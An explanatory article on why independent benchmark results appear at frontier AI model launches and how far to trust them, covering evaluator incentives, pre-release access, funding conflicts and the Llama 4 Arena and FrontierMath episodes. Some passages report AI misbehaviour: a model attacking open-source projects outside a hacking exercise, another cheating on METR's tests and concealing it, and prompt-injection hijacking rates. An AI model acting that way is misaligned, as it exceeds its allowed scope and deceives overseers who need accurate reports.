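# Independent benchmark results at the release of frontier AI models: why they are published and how much weight they deserve

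## What is published on the day a frontier model is released?

Independent benchmark results are test scores for an AI model that someone other than its maker has measured and published. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models on the same work. Independent results matter most when a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, is released. The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, publishes its own scores that day. Outside testers often publish theirs within hours, and the two sets sometimes give different impressions of the model.

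OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a good example because a lot was published that day and some of it conflicted. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave its launch materials to at least one news outlet in advance and held a closed press briefing that morning. The news broke at 11:00 am Pacific time. VentureBeat's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) and Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) appeared seven seconds apart. Both headlines came from OpenAI president Greg Brockman's closing line at the briefing. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

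OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains a table of 40 results in nine groups, including computer use, coding and cybersecurity. The table compares Astra with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, three of Anthropic's Claude models, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Many cells are empty, and Gemini has a score in only eight rows. Astra usually comes out ahead, but a Claude model beats it in five rows. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra scored 57.2%.

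Most of Astra's numbers in the table are developer-reported, meaning that the company that made the model measured and published them itself. These include its 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran that test with Astra's production safeguards off. The rivals' numbers come from several sources, identified only in the footnotes. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it used Claude figures that the benchmark's creators had reproduced. On BenchCAD, the Claude scores reflect three changes to the test, which Anthropic describes in its system card for Fable 5.1, the document in which it reports on the model's testing and risks. Two rows report indexes from an outside firm, Artificial Analysis.

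OpenAI also published praise from outsiders. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks, called Astra "the best model we've ever tested". Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI wrote one line about the end of one era and the start of another. The same page has endorsements from companies that had tried the model early, such as the legal software firm Harvey.

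Kamradt's organisation, ARC Prize, published its own account, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then reach the goal. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished. Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels, the figure in Kamradt's quotation.

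On its own page, ARC Prize reported Astra's scores in two harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and memory during a test. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. OpenAI published only the higher score, with a footnote about the harness. ARC Prize also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", on the same day that Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

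The same post shows how much scores depend on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. OpenAI's table gives the best score at any effort, so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting may well get worse results than the table shows.

A much cooler result came from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and the services that host them. Its launch-day text survives in quotation. One person who quoted it was the programmer and blogger Simon Willison: Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, reproduced the passage in which the firm gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index. That was level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also trailed Muse Spark 1.3, a model that Meta had just released. (By 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) had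 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 for first place, on a revised index.)

OpenAI included this result in its table, which lists 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.7 for Fable 5.1. So OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent" model on a page whose only general-purpose index put it fourth of six. Artificial Analysis also has an index for coding agents. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, a trade brief on the firm's post, lists Astra at 67 and Fable 5.1 in the lead at 70. OpenAI's table leaves the cell for Fable 5.1 on that index blank. OpenAI may have compiled the row before that score existed, but a reader with only its table would still have missed the leader.

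Hardly anyone could check any of this by trying the model themselves, because OpenAI released Astra that day to "a limited set of organizations". It promised access for paying ChatGPT users and through its API over the following days. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) covered the staggered release for Semafor. The headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'* (Schoon, 2026) ended with "that you can't use just yet".

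Willison was among those still waiting for access when he posted at 8:18 pm. He could already quote both outside results, and he pointed out that the 99.9% depended on the harness. He described OpenAI's benchmarks as "self-reported". He wrote that he had not tried the model and so did not "have a great deal to say about it yet", but would write more once he had access.

### Who tests the models, and what they publish

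Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize do rather different jobs, but both are third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not develop. Both had results for Astra before the public could use it, so both must have had pre-release access, which is permission from the developer to test a model early.

Artificial Analysis has benchmarked more than 500 models, and at a launch it ranks the new model against others. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmark scores. Version 4.3, which is newer than the one in OpenAI's table, has ten components. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* lists Humanity's Last Exam, the coding test Terminal-Bench and the scientific programming test SciCode among them. The firm also reports how much it costs to run the index on a model. Its launch post on Astra noted that OpenAI was charging 2.5 times the current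 price of GPT-5.6 Sol per unit of text, and that Astra therefore cost more to run on the index even though it used less text.

ARC Prize owns one series of benchmarks and can examine results on it in much more depth. Its post on Astra gives the model's scores and also describes how it played, which an index number cannot show. While playing, Astra kept notes in an algebraic shorthand it had devised, recording where objects were and which moves had to come next. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote small programs for particular games, including a maze solver and a tool that predicted how patrols would move. The post covers only one kind of task, though, and ARC Prize itself stresses that its games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world.

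Epoch AI is somewhere between the two. It is a research group that studies trends in AI, runs other people's benchmarks and has its own, FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes, without an answer key. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A high rank means that people liked a model's answers, which is related to the answers being correct but not the same.

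Safety evaluators test what dangerous things a model could do, or whether it misbehaves. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is the best known. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task at which it predicts a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it in 2025, and published a report that included a time-horizon test. METR stated in the report that it had not assessed the model's alignment or the risk that people would misuse it. Wikipedia's *METR* article lists several other models, from both OpenAI and Anthropic, on which the group has worked with the developer before release.

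OpenAI published much of this work on Astra in its own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card includes findings from Apollo Research, which tests for deception and sabotage and had three days with a near-final version of the model. It also includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan of whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could hijack Astra. These attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time when the attacker had fifteen attempts at each scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other testers publish separately. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on its evaluation and then published its own post, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

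The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises its findings across many models in areas relevant to national security and public safety. When a model is released, the developer's system card may include the institute's findings. Astra's system card, for example, describes difficult hacking exercises that the institute ran in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise, for instance by attacking open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out using the internet, it went outside the exercise in 2 of 500 runs.

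The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI and other companies let both institutes test models before release, but the British institute could not properly check the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, before it launched.

### How common outside results are

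Astra's release documents included unusually many third-party tests. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined the technical reports that accompany open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Türkoğlu used the documentation of Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used collection of code for running such models, to find 64 eligible reports from 2020 onwards, then drew 40 at random, spread across the years. Only 8 of the 40 included any third-party evaluation.

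Developers often took rival models' scores from other reports. Twenty-two reports included some or all scores copied this way, and in 8 the developers reran the rivals under one set-up. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, because a developer cannot always run a competitor's model. But two teams may test differently, and then part of the gap between their scores comes from the difference in testing. Developers who rerun rival models do not always report outside testing. Mistral 7B reports reruns of every rival and mentions an independent human evaluation, while OLMoE reports only evaluations run by its own developers.

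To produce these counts, two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read all 40 reports and answered the same questions about each, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the passages they quoted appear in the reports, but no human has yet checked whether the models interpreted them correctly. On the questions that matter here, the two models agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.73 and 0.88. The counts are probably close to right, though both models could have misread a passage in the same way.

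A bigger limitation is that the study looked only at documents that developers wrote, so it would have missed a score that a tester published on its own site, as Artificial Analysis did for Astra. It also left out closed models such as Astra and Claude, and the 80 model designs in the library whose documentation links to no paper. Those designs are the least documented, so including them would probably have lowered the share with outside testing further. Eight in 40 is decent evidence that developers of open models seldom report outside tests in their own papers, but it is weak evidence of how many such tests exist, since anyone with enough computing power can download an open model and run one.

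## Why do evaluators publish at launch, and why do developers help them?

A closed model such as Astra runs only where its developer allows, so outsiders need the developer's permission to test it before release. An independent score on launch day therefore requires both the evaluator and the developer to cooperate, and they have different reasons for doing so.

### The evaluators' reasons

Artificial Analysis grew out of a buyer's need to compare models. In 2023, its co-founder Micah Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and had to find the smallest language model that was good enough for each step, according to Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview with him and his co-founder George Cameron. Hill-Smith said that hardly anyone was testing all the models independently, and nobody was comparing their quality with their speed and cost. He and Cameron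 built a website to do this as a side project and launched it in January 2024.

Hill-Smith and Cameron decided to run every test themselves, in the same way for every model, rather than fill the site with the developers' own scores. Each company prompted the models in its own way, and when rivals are a few points apart, a different prompt can be enough to change the order. Hill-Smith's example is from 2023, when Google presented Gemini 1.0 Ultra and, as he tells it, needed a score that would put the model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4. Google got one on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, with an elaborate set-up that used 32 chains of reasoning (solutions written out step by step).

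In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no other score to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, and few reports contained enough detail to explain why. Where a developer and an outsider had both published a result, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers gave none.

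The collection depends on what 30 organisations contributed, and it must include thousands of models that few people use. The share of scores with a second source is probably much higher for a well-known model like Astra. The frequent disagreement matters more here, because it shows how common the problem of copied scores is.

Developers also choose which tests to report and have little reason to put poor results at the top of their announcements, but outsiders can publish results that developers leave out. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) came out on 23 April, the day OpenAI released the model. GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index by three points, but on the firm's test of factual knowledge it usually guessed when it did not know an answer. Its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus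 4.7.

Evaluators publish on the first day mainly because people are paying attention then, though the results would be just as true a month later. VentureBeat's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro, retaking AI crown with 2x reasoning* relied on Artificial Analysis's evaluation to report that Google was back in the lead. Without an outside result, a journalist writing that day has only the developer's claims about how good the model is.

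Rankings also go out of date quickly. In 2026 Google took first place on the Intelligence Index in February, OpenAI in April and Anthropic in June. An evaluator that took a month to test each model would often publish its results when a rival was about to overtake that model. The publicity presumably helps too, since Artificial Analysis makes its money by selling reports and private tests to companies, though nobody pays to be on its public site.

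For buyers, the most useful part of a launch-day result may be the price. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* used Artificial Analysis's figures to compare the new model with Claude Opus 4.8. Running the whole index cost $9,940 on Fable 5 and $4,970 on Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. A company can use that comparison on the first day, even if only to decide to stay with the older model. It is harder to say how many companies choose a model within days of its release, and a firm that has built a product around one model may take much longer to switch.

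### The developers' reasons

A developer that gives outsiders early access may get a bad result on launch day, when most people are watching, as OpenAI did when Artificial Analysis put Astra level with its predecessor. Developers take the risk because people are more likely to believe a score that the company did not produce. When ARC Prize announced ARC Prize Verified, a programme that certifies scores on its hidden tasks, it wrote that organisations were eager to announce their ARC-AGI scores and used them to promote models at product launches and even to raise money for start-ups. Companies that pass get a badge to show beside the score.

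Google's launch of Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how prominent such a number can be. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes the announcement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The first fact Pichai gave about the model was its 77.1% score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the ARC series. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, also singled out that test. ARC Prize noted in its review of 2025 that, by the end of the year, all four major American labs were reporting ARC-AGI results in the documents that accompany their models.

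OpenAI has used Artificial Analysis in the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* cited the firm's Coding Index as evidence that the model was state of the art and cheap to run. Developers also quote less flattering results, and OpenAI's table for Astra included the index on which the model came fourth of six. But most people read the top of the page, where a developer naturally puts its best outside result.

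Hill-Smith gave Latent Space another reason developers cooperate. Every lab wants to believe that its competitors cannot manipulate the rankings, he said, so none has objected to his firm's checks.

Developers probably also cooperate because refusing early access usually only delays the result. Once a model is on sale, an evaluator can pay for access and publish whatever it finds. If the developer cooperates, the evaluator can publish while the press is still writing about the model, and has time to fix technical problems that might have lowered the score.

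### How pre-release access works

The developer usually gives the evaluator a private endpoint, an address on its servers where the evaluator can send test questions before the public has access. The evaluator runs its benchmarks, prepares its charts and publishes when the developer announces the model.

Artificial Analysis wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) that Google DeepMind had given it pre-release access to the model. The post appeared on 19 February, the day of the launch, but its charts are dated 18 February, so the main results were ready the day before. Google had also given the firm early access to the previous model in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025). On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that it had "supported Anthropic with pre-release evaluation" of Claude Fable 5.1.

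OpenAI let the firm test GPT-5.5 at all five settings of reasoning effort, which made the report more useful. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 matched the index score of Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, and the index cost about $1,200 to run on GPT-5.5, compared with $4,800 on Claude. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached the same score for about $900. If OpenAI had given access only to the highest setting, buyers would have had to wait for the medium-effort comparison.

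Results this detailed probably could not appear on launch day unless the evaluator had access to the model beforehand. Artificial Analysis runs every component of its index repeatedly to reduce the effect of chance. A tester that first saw the model at the announcement would have to complete those runs and write up the results within hours.

With early access, the model an evaluator tests on a private endpoint may not be the one customers get. Hill-Smith acknowledged this in the interview. Under what his firm calls a mystery shopper policy, it registers accounts that the developer cannot trace to it and reruns the tests on the public service. This check can't begin until the public service is available, so it can't protect people who read the results on the morning of the launch.

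The time allowed for testing also affects what an evaluator can publish. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported the model's scores on two older benchmarks at both maximum and high effort. On ARC-AGI-3, the newest and hardest benchmark, ARC Prize had tested only high effort, which it attributed to a short testing window. The model scored a record 30.2%, but the result doesn't show whether more thinking would have raised the score, or by how much.

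ARC Prize is unusual in publishing its testing terms. Its *Official Testing Policy* allows it to sign confidentiality agreements with developers and requires all developers to keep no data from the tests. The policy also warns them not to use the evaluations as a development tool or expect repeated feedback for tuning a model. ARC Prize publishes results for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after its release, and sponsors cannot impose a longer embargo. This rule prevents a bad score from being withheld indefinitely, but it does not guarantee that readers will have a score on launch day.

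### Safety testers and governments

Safety evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also get early access. They want to find dangers in time for the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back, rather than help anyone choose a product. Their work can succeed without any public score, and some of it comes out weeks after the release or only in the developer's system card.

Governments have begun to ask for this kind of testing. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) covers what followed. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Companies may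 therefore find it difficult to refuse a framework that is officially voluntary.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, adds outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. The first minimum standards concern the companies' internal controls, so the audits may never produce scores that customers could compare.

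Little of the American testing reaches the public. In early November the administration was refusing even to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is more open, but it publishes on dangerous abilities and failures of safeguards. For general comparisons, readers still depend on private organisations and the access that developers give them.

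### Claude Fable 5 and the gaps in the record

The release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 shows how that access can break down. Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Anthropic's filters screened every request for certain subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter flagged a request, the user got either a refusal or an answer from the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days.

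The retention rule conflicted directly with ARC Prize's policy. ARC Prize's hidden tasks are useful only while developers have not seen them, but every test sends them to the developer's servers. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests and said it would post results if it could get them without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators held back private prompts.

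ARC Prize's *Results* now gives Fable 5 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but it still has no score for ARC-AGI-3. It is unclear what changed to allow the first two scores, and the retention rule may not be the only reason the third is missing. ARC Prize will not spend more than $10,000 on a single run, for instance, and Fable 5 was expensive.

On 10 July, Alberto Romero's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6 Sol the best model in the world, but noted that Anthropic's Fable was still "pending testing". Sol had just scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest score on record. Two weeks later Claude Opus 5 beat it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* also reported that, according to ARC Prize, Anthropic's "Fable-class" models had reached around 20%. ARC Prize's results page has no such score for Fable 5, so it is unclear which model and which games the figure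 refers to. If the figure is roughly right, OpenAI held the record in early July only because nobody had published a score for Anthropic's best model.

Other testers went ahead and had to decide how to handle the filters. Artificial Analysis (2026) published on launch day, with Fable 5 in first place at 64.9. It recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, and counted those answers in the score. The score is therefore a fair guide to the product for customers who had the same fallback switched on, but a poorer guide to Fable 5 itself.

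Vals AI, another firm that tests models on economically useful tasks, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. In one, Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and in the other every refusal counted as a failure. The overall index barely differed, at 75.14% and 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Because the effect of refusals varied so much by subject, a chemist and a web developer could reasonably have drawn opposite conclusions about the model.

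Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those on which Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5. When the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over were included, the pass rate was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. The evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done what, because the software did not mark the switch in the answer.

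Developers can thus largely choose who tests a model before release, because they decide who gets an endpoint, for how many days, at which settings and on what data terms. A launch page may name the testers who had access, but it does not list those the developer turned away. Anthropic applied its retention rule to every user, so nothing suggests that it was trying to avoid ARC Prize in particular, though the effect on the leaderboard was the same as if it had been.

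After release, a developer has much less control, because evaluators can buy access like anyone else. Prominent evaluators also do not seem to lose pre-release access for publishing unwelcome results. Artificial Analysis published GPT-5.5's poor hallucination rate in April, and in September it again received a new OpenAI model early enough to publish a score on launch day. But this is only one firm, and developers like to quote its index. A small evaluator with an unflattering test and no audience has less to offer in return for access.

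## How independent are the independent evaluators?

Evaluators may depend on developers for access, money, permission to publish and, in some cases, the test itself. Most depend on them for some of these but not all.

### Who pays

Some of Artificial Analysis's customers are companies whose models it ranks. On its page for business customers, it invites AI labs to ask about "private benchmarking and launch support". The founders told Latent Space that they keep this work separate from the public rankings, and Cameron said that "you can't pay us for better results". It is unclear how much of the firm's income comes from labs. If the share is large, the firm could lose significant income by giving a customer a bad score. But it would probably lose more if people stopped trusting the rankings, because it is known mainly for them.

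Investors are another possible source of influence. Adam D'Angelo, one of eight backers listed by Artificial Analysis, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. This link looked more awkward in September, when the firm revised its index within days of the launch of Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, and Astra moved up to a tie for first place. Hill-Smith, the firm's chief executive, had told Latent Space that it works to ensure that no one can manipulate its results "in any way", but he was answering a question about AI labs. An investor could also affect the ranking without changing any scores, by influencing the choice of tests. Still, Astra ranked behind models from Anthropic and Meta on launch day, which is decent evidence against favouritism.

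Another of the eight investors is Shawn Wang, known as swyx. He conducted the Latent Space interview, in which the founders gave their fullest account of how they protect their independence.

Arena earns much more from the industry it ranks. Its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The buyers are AI labs and other businesses that want detailed results from Arena's voters. A company press release from January, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs Arena works with. Chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos told reporters that many people "still see us as like an open-source project".

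When Arena introduced the service in LMArena's *New Product*, it promised to evaluate all models by the same method, regardless of its commercial interests. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check part of this, but not the remaining votes or what Arena tells its customers in private.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. Its *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. This kind of funding gives Epoch less reason to please a developer. But Epoch has also done commissioned work for OpenAI, which caused more trouble than anything in the commercial firms' finances.

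### Who controls access to the model

Artificial Analysis's mystery shopper policy is meant to catch a developer that offers a better model on a private endpoint than the one it sells. Hill-Smith said the firm runs its intelligence and speed tests through anonymous accounts and tells the labs that it does.

Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* forbids companies that serve models from recognising the firm's traffic and treating it differently, or from giving it a different version of the model from the one they advertise. The firm compares results from its main account with results from independent accounts that it creates as an ordinary developer would. If it suspects a breach, it can measure again from a public account, remove the company from its rankings and tell the public why.

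These checks begin only once a model is on sale. They could then expose a developer that had supplied a special version for testing, and the risk of exposure is probably a good deterrent. But the written rules mostly cover the speed and quality of public endpoints, and they don't commit the firm to rerunning the Intelligence Index after a pre-release test. Hill-Smith's description implies that the firm does rerun intelligence tests, but it is unclear how soon or for which models. Full repeats of the index are presumably much rarer than the speed tests, which run every six hours, because the index costs far more to run.

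An anonymous account also hides the evaluator's identity but not its questions. Many benchmark questions are public, so a developer determined to cheat could program its servers to recognise them from any account. Artificial Analysis explicitly bans identifying its traffic by the content of the requests, but enforcing the ban would be difficult because both accounts would get the same special treatment and their results would match.

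### Llama 4 and the private variants on Arena

Testers have received a different model from the one released to the public at least once. In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. The version on Arena, then called LMArena, was labelled "Experimental", and Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025).

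LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. That article reproduced a user's post putting the model in 32nd place. The votes for the experimental version were genuine, but they were very little help to a buyer judging the released model.

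Later that month, a group led by researchers at Cohere, a company that also makes language models, argued that the problem went well beyond Meta. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The group also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025 to look for unreleased models under code names. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. A developer could see every variant's score privately and publish only the best.

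Every Arena score contains some random error. A developer that publishes the highest of many scores will tend to pick a variant that got lucky, so the published score will be too high on average. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

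LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly states that the margins of error of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can publish the better of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported, in one passage of their paper, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in.

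A rough calculation suggests that luck alone gives a gain nearer to LMArena's figure. The margins of error in the experiment with identical copies were about 20 points either way, so the best of ten identical models would score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require variants that voters really liked to different degrees. LMArena thinks it is good if its site helps developers find the variants voters prefer. The Llama 4 episode makes that less certain, because Meta released a different model from the variant voters liked.

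Singh and colleagues also criticized unequal access to data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Developers can train on this data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as the judge, so the result does not show what would happen in the live rankings.

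The researchers acknowledged that Cohere had a stake in the outcome. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to voters less often than rivals' models. LMArena denied favouring anyone and said that any developer could test as many variants as it liked, capacity permitting. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, at least twice as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

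The rules are stricter now. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants its score listed before the model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Arena also marks a score as preliminary if the votes came in before release, and keeps the mark until it has enough new votes. New votes correct well for lucky selection because people cast them after the developer has chosen which version to release.

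In April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still included a sentence letting the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. Arena has since removed that sentence. Developers may still test several variants in private, and Arena shares those results only with them. Readers can see how the chosen variant did, but not how many others the developer tried.

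### Who can review the text

METR depended on OpenAI in a different way for its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. In return, METR saw much more than a customer would. OpenAI gave it the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and information about incidents inside the company.

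METR put the terms of OpenAI's review at the top of the report and explained them in a footnote. The two had an informal understanding that the review would look only for confidential information, and METR stated that it had not changed any conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. METR could freely publish any work that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on anything else. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

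The report supports METR's account of the review. METR wrote that the model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested in its standard harness, and that it sometimes concealed misbehaviour. A company using its approval to protect its image would probably have wanted those sentences softened. But METR's overall verdict on risk was mild, so OpenAI had little reason to use its veto. The arrangement would face a much harder test if METR concluded from confidential evidence that the model was too dangerous to release.

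METR also relied on OpenAI for some of its evidence, so its opinion of Sol's abilities was not fully independent. Because the cheating had made METR's own measurement of Sol's time horizon unreliable, METR based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models partly on long-term trends in AI and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR was open about this reliance too.

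An evaluator could avoid these restrictions by testing only what any customer can buy. But then it would not see the company's internal incidents or the model's unfiltered reasoning. METR considers deep access to a company's internal systems necessary for detecting a model that has learned to hide its faults. ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis need less access because they only measure how well a model does on a set of tasks.

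### Who owns the test

Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without saying who had funded it. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%, when other leading models had scored below 2%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but did not say who owned the problems or who had the answers.

OpenAI's role in Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark came out in January 2025, after a contractor of Epoch's complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, acknowledged that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions (Fortune, 2025). He apologised and said that the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. One commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* saw "an incredibly obvious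 conflict of interest".

Epoch AI gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch could still have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it conceded that it should have been more open with them.

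OpenAI's access to the answers mattered more for the scores than its funding did. A company that has the answers could train a model on them, perhaps unintentionally, which would raise the model's score without improving its mathematics. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's figure for o3, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* also quoted his warning that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on problems whose answers OpenAI didn't have.

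Epoch promised to tell contributors and the public at the outset who its sponsors are. It also prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI, which makes it possible to check whether access to the other solutions has helped OpenAI's models. If a model had memorised answers, it should do much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on these 50.

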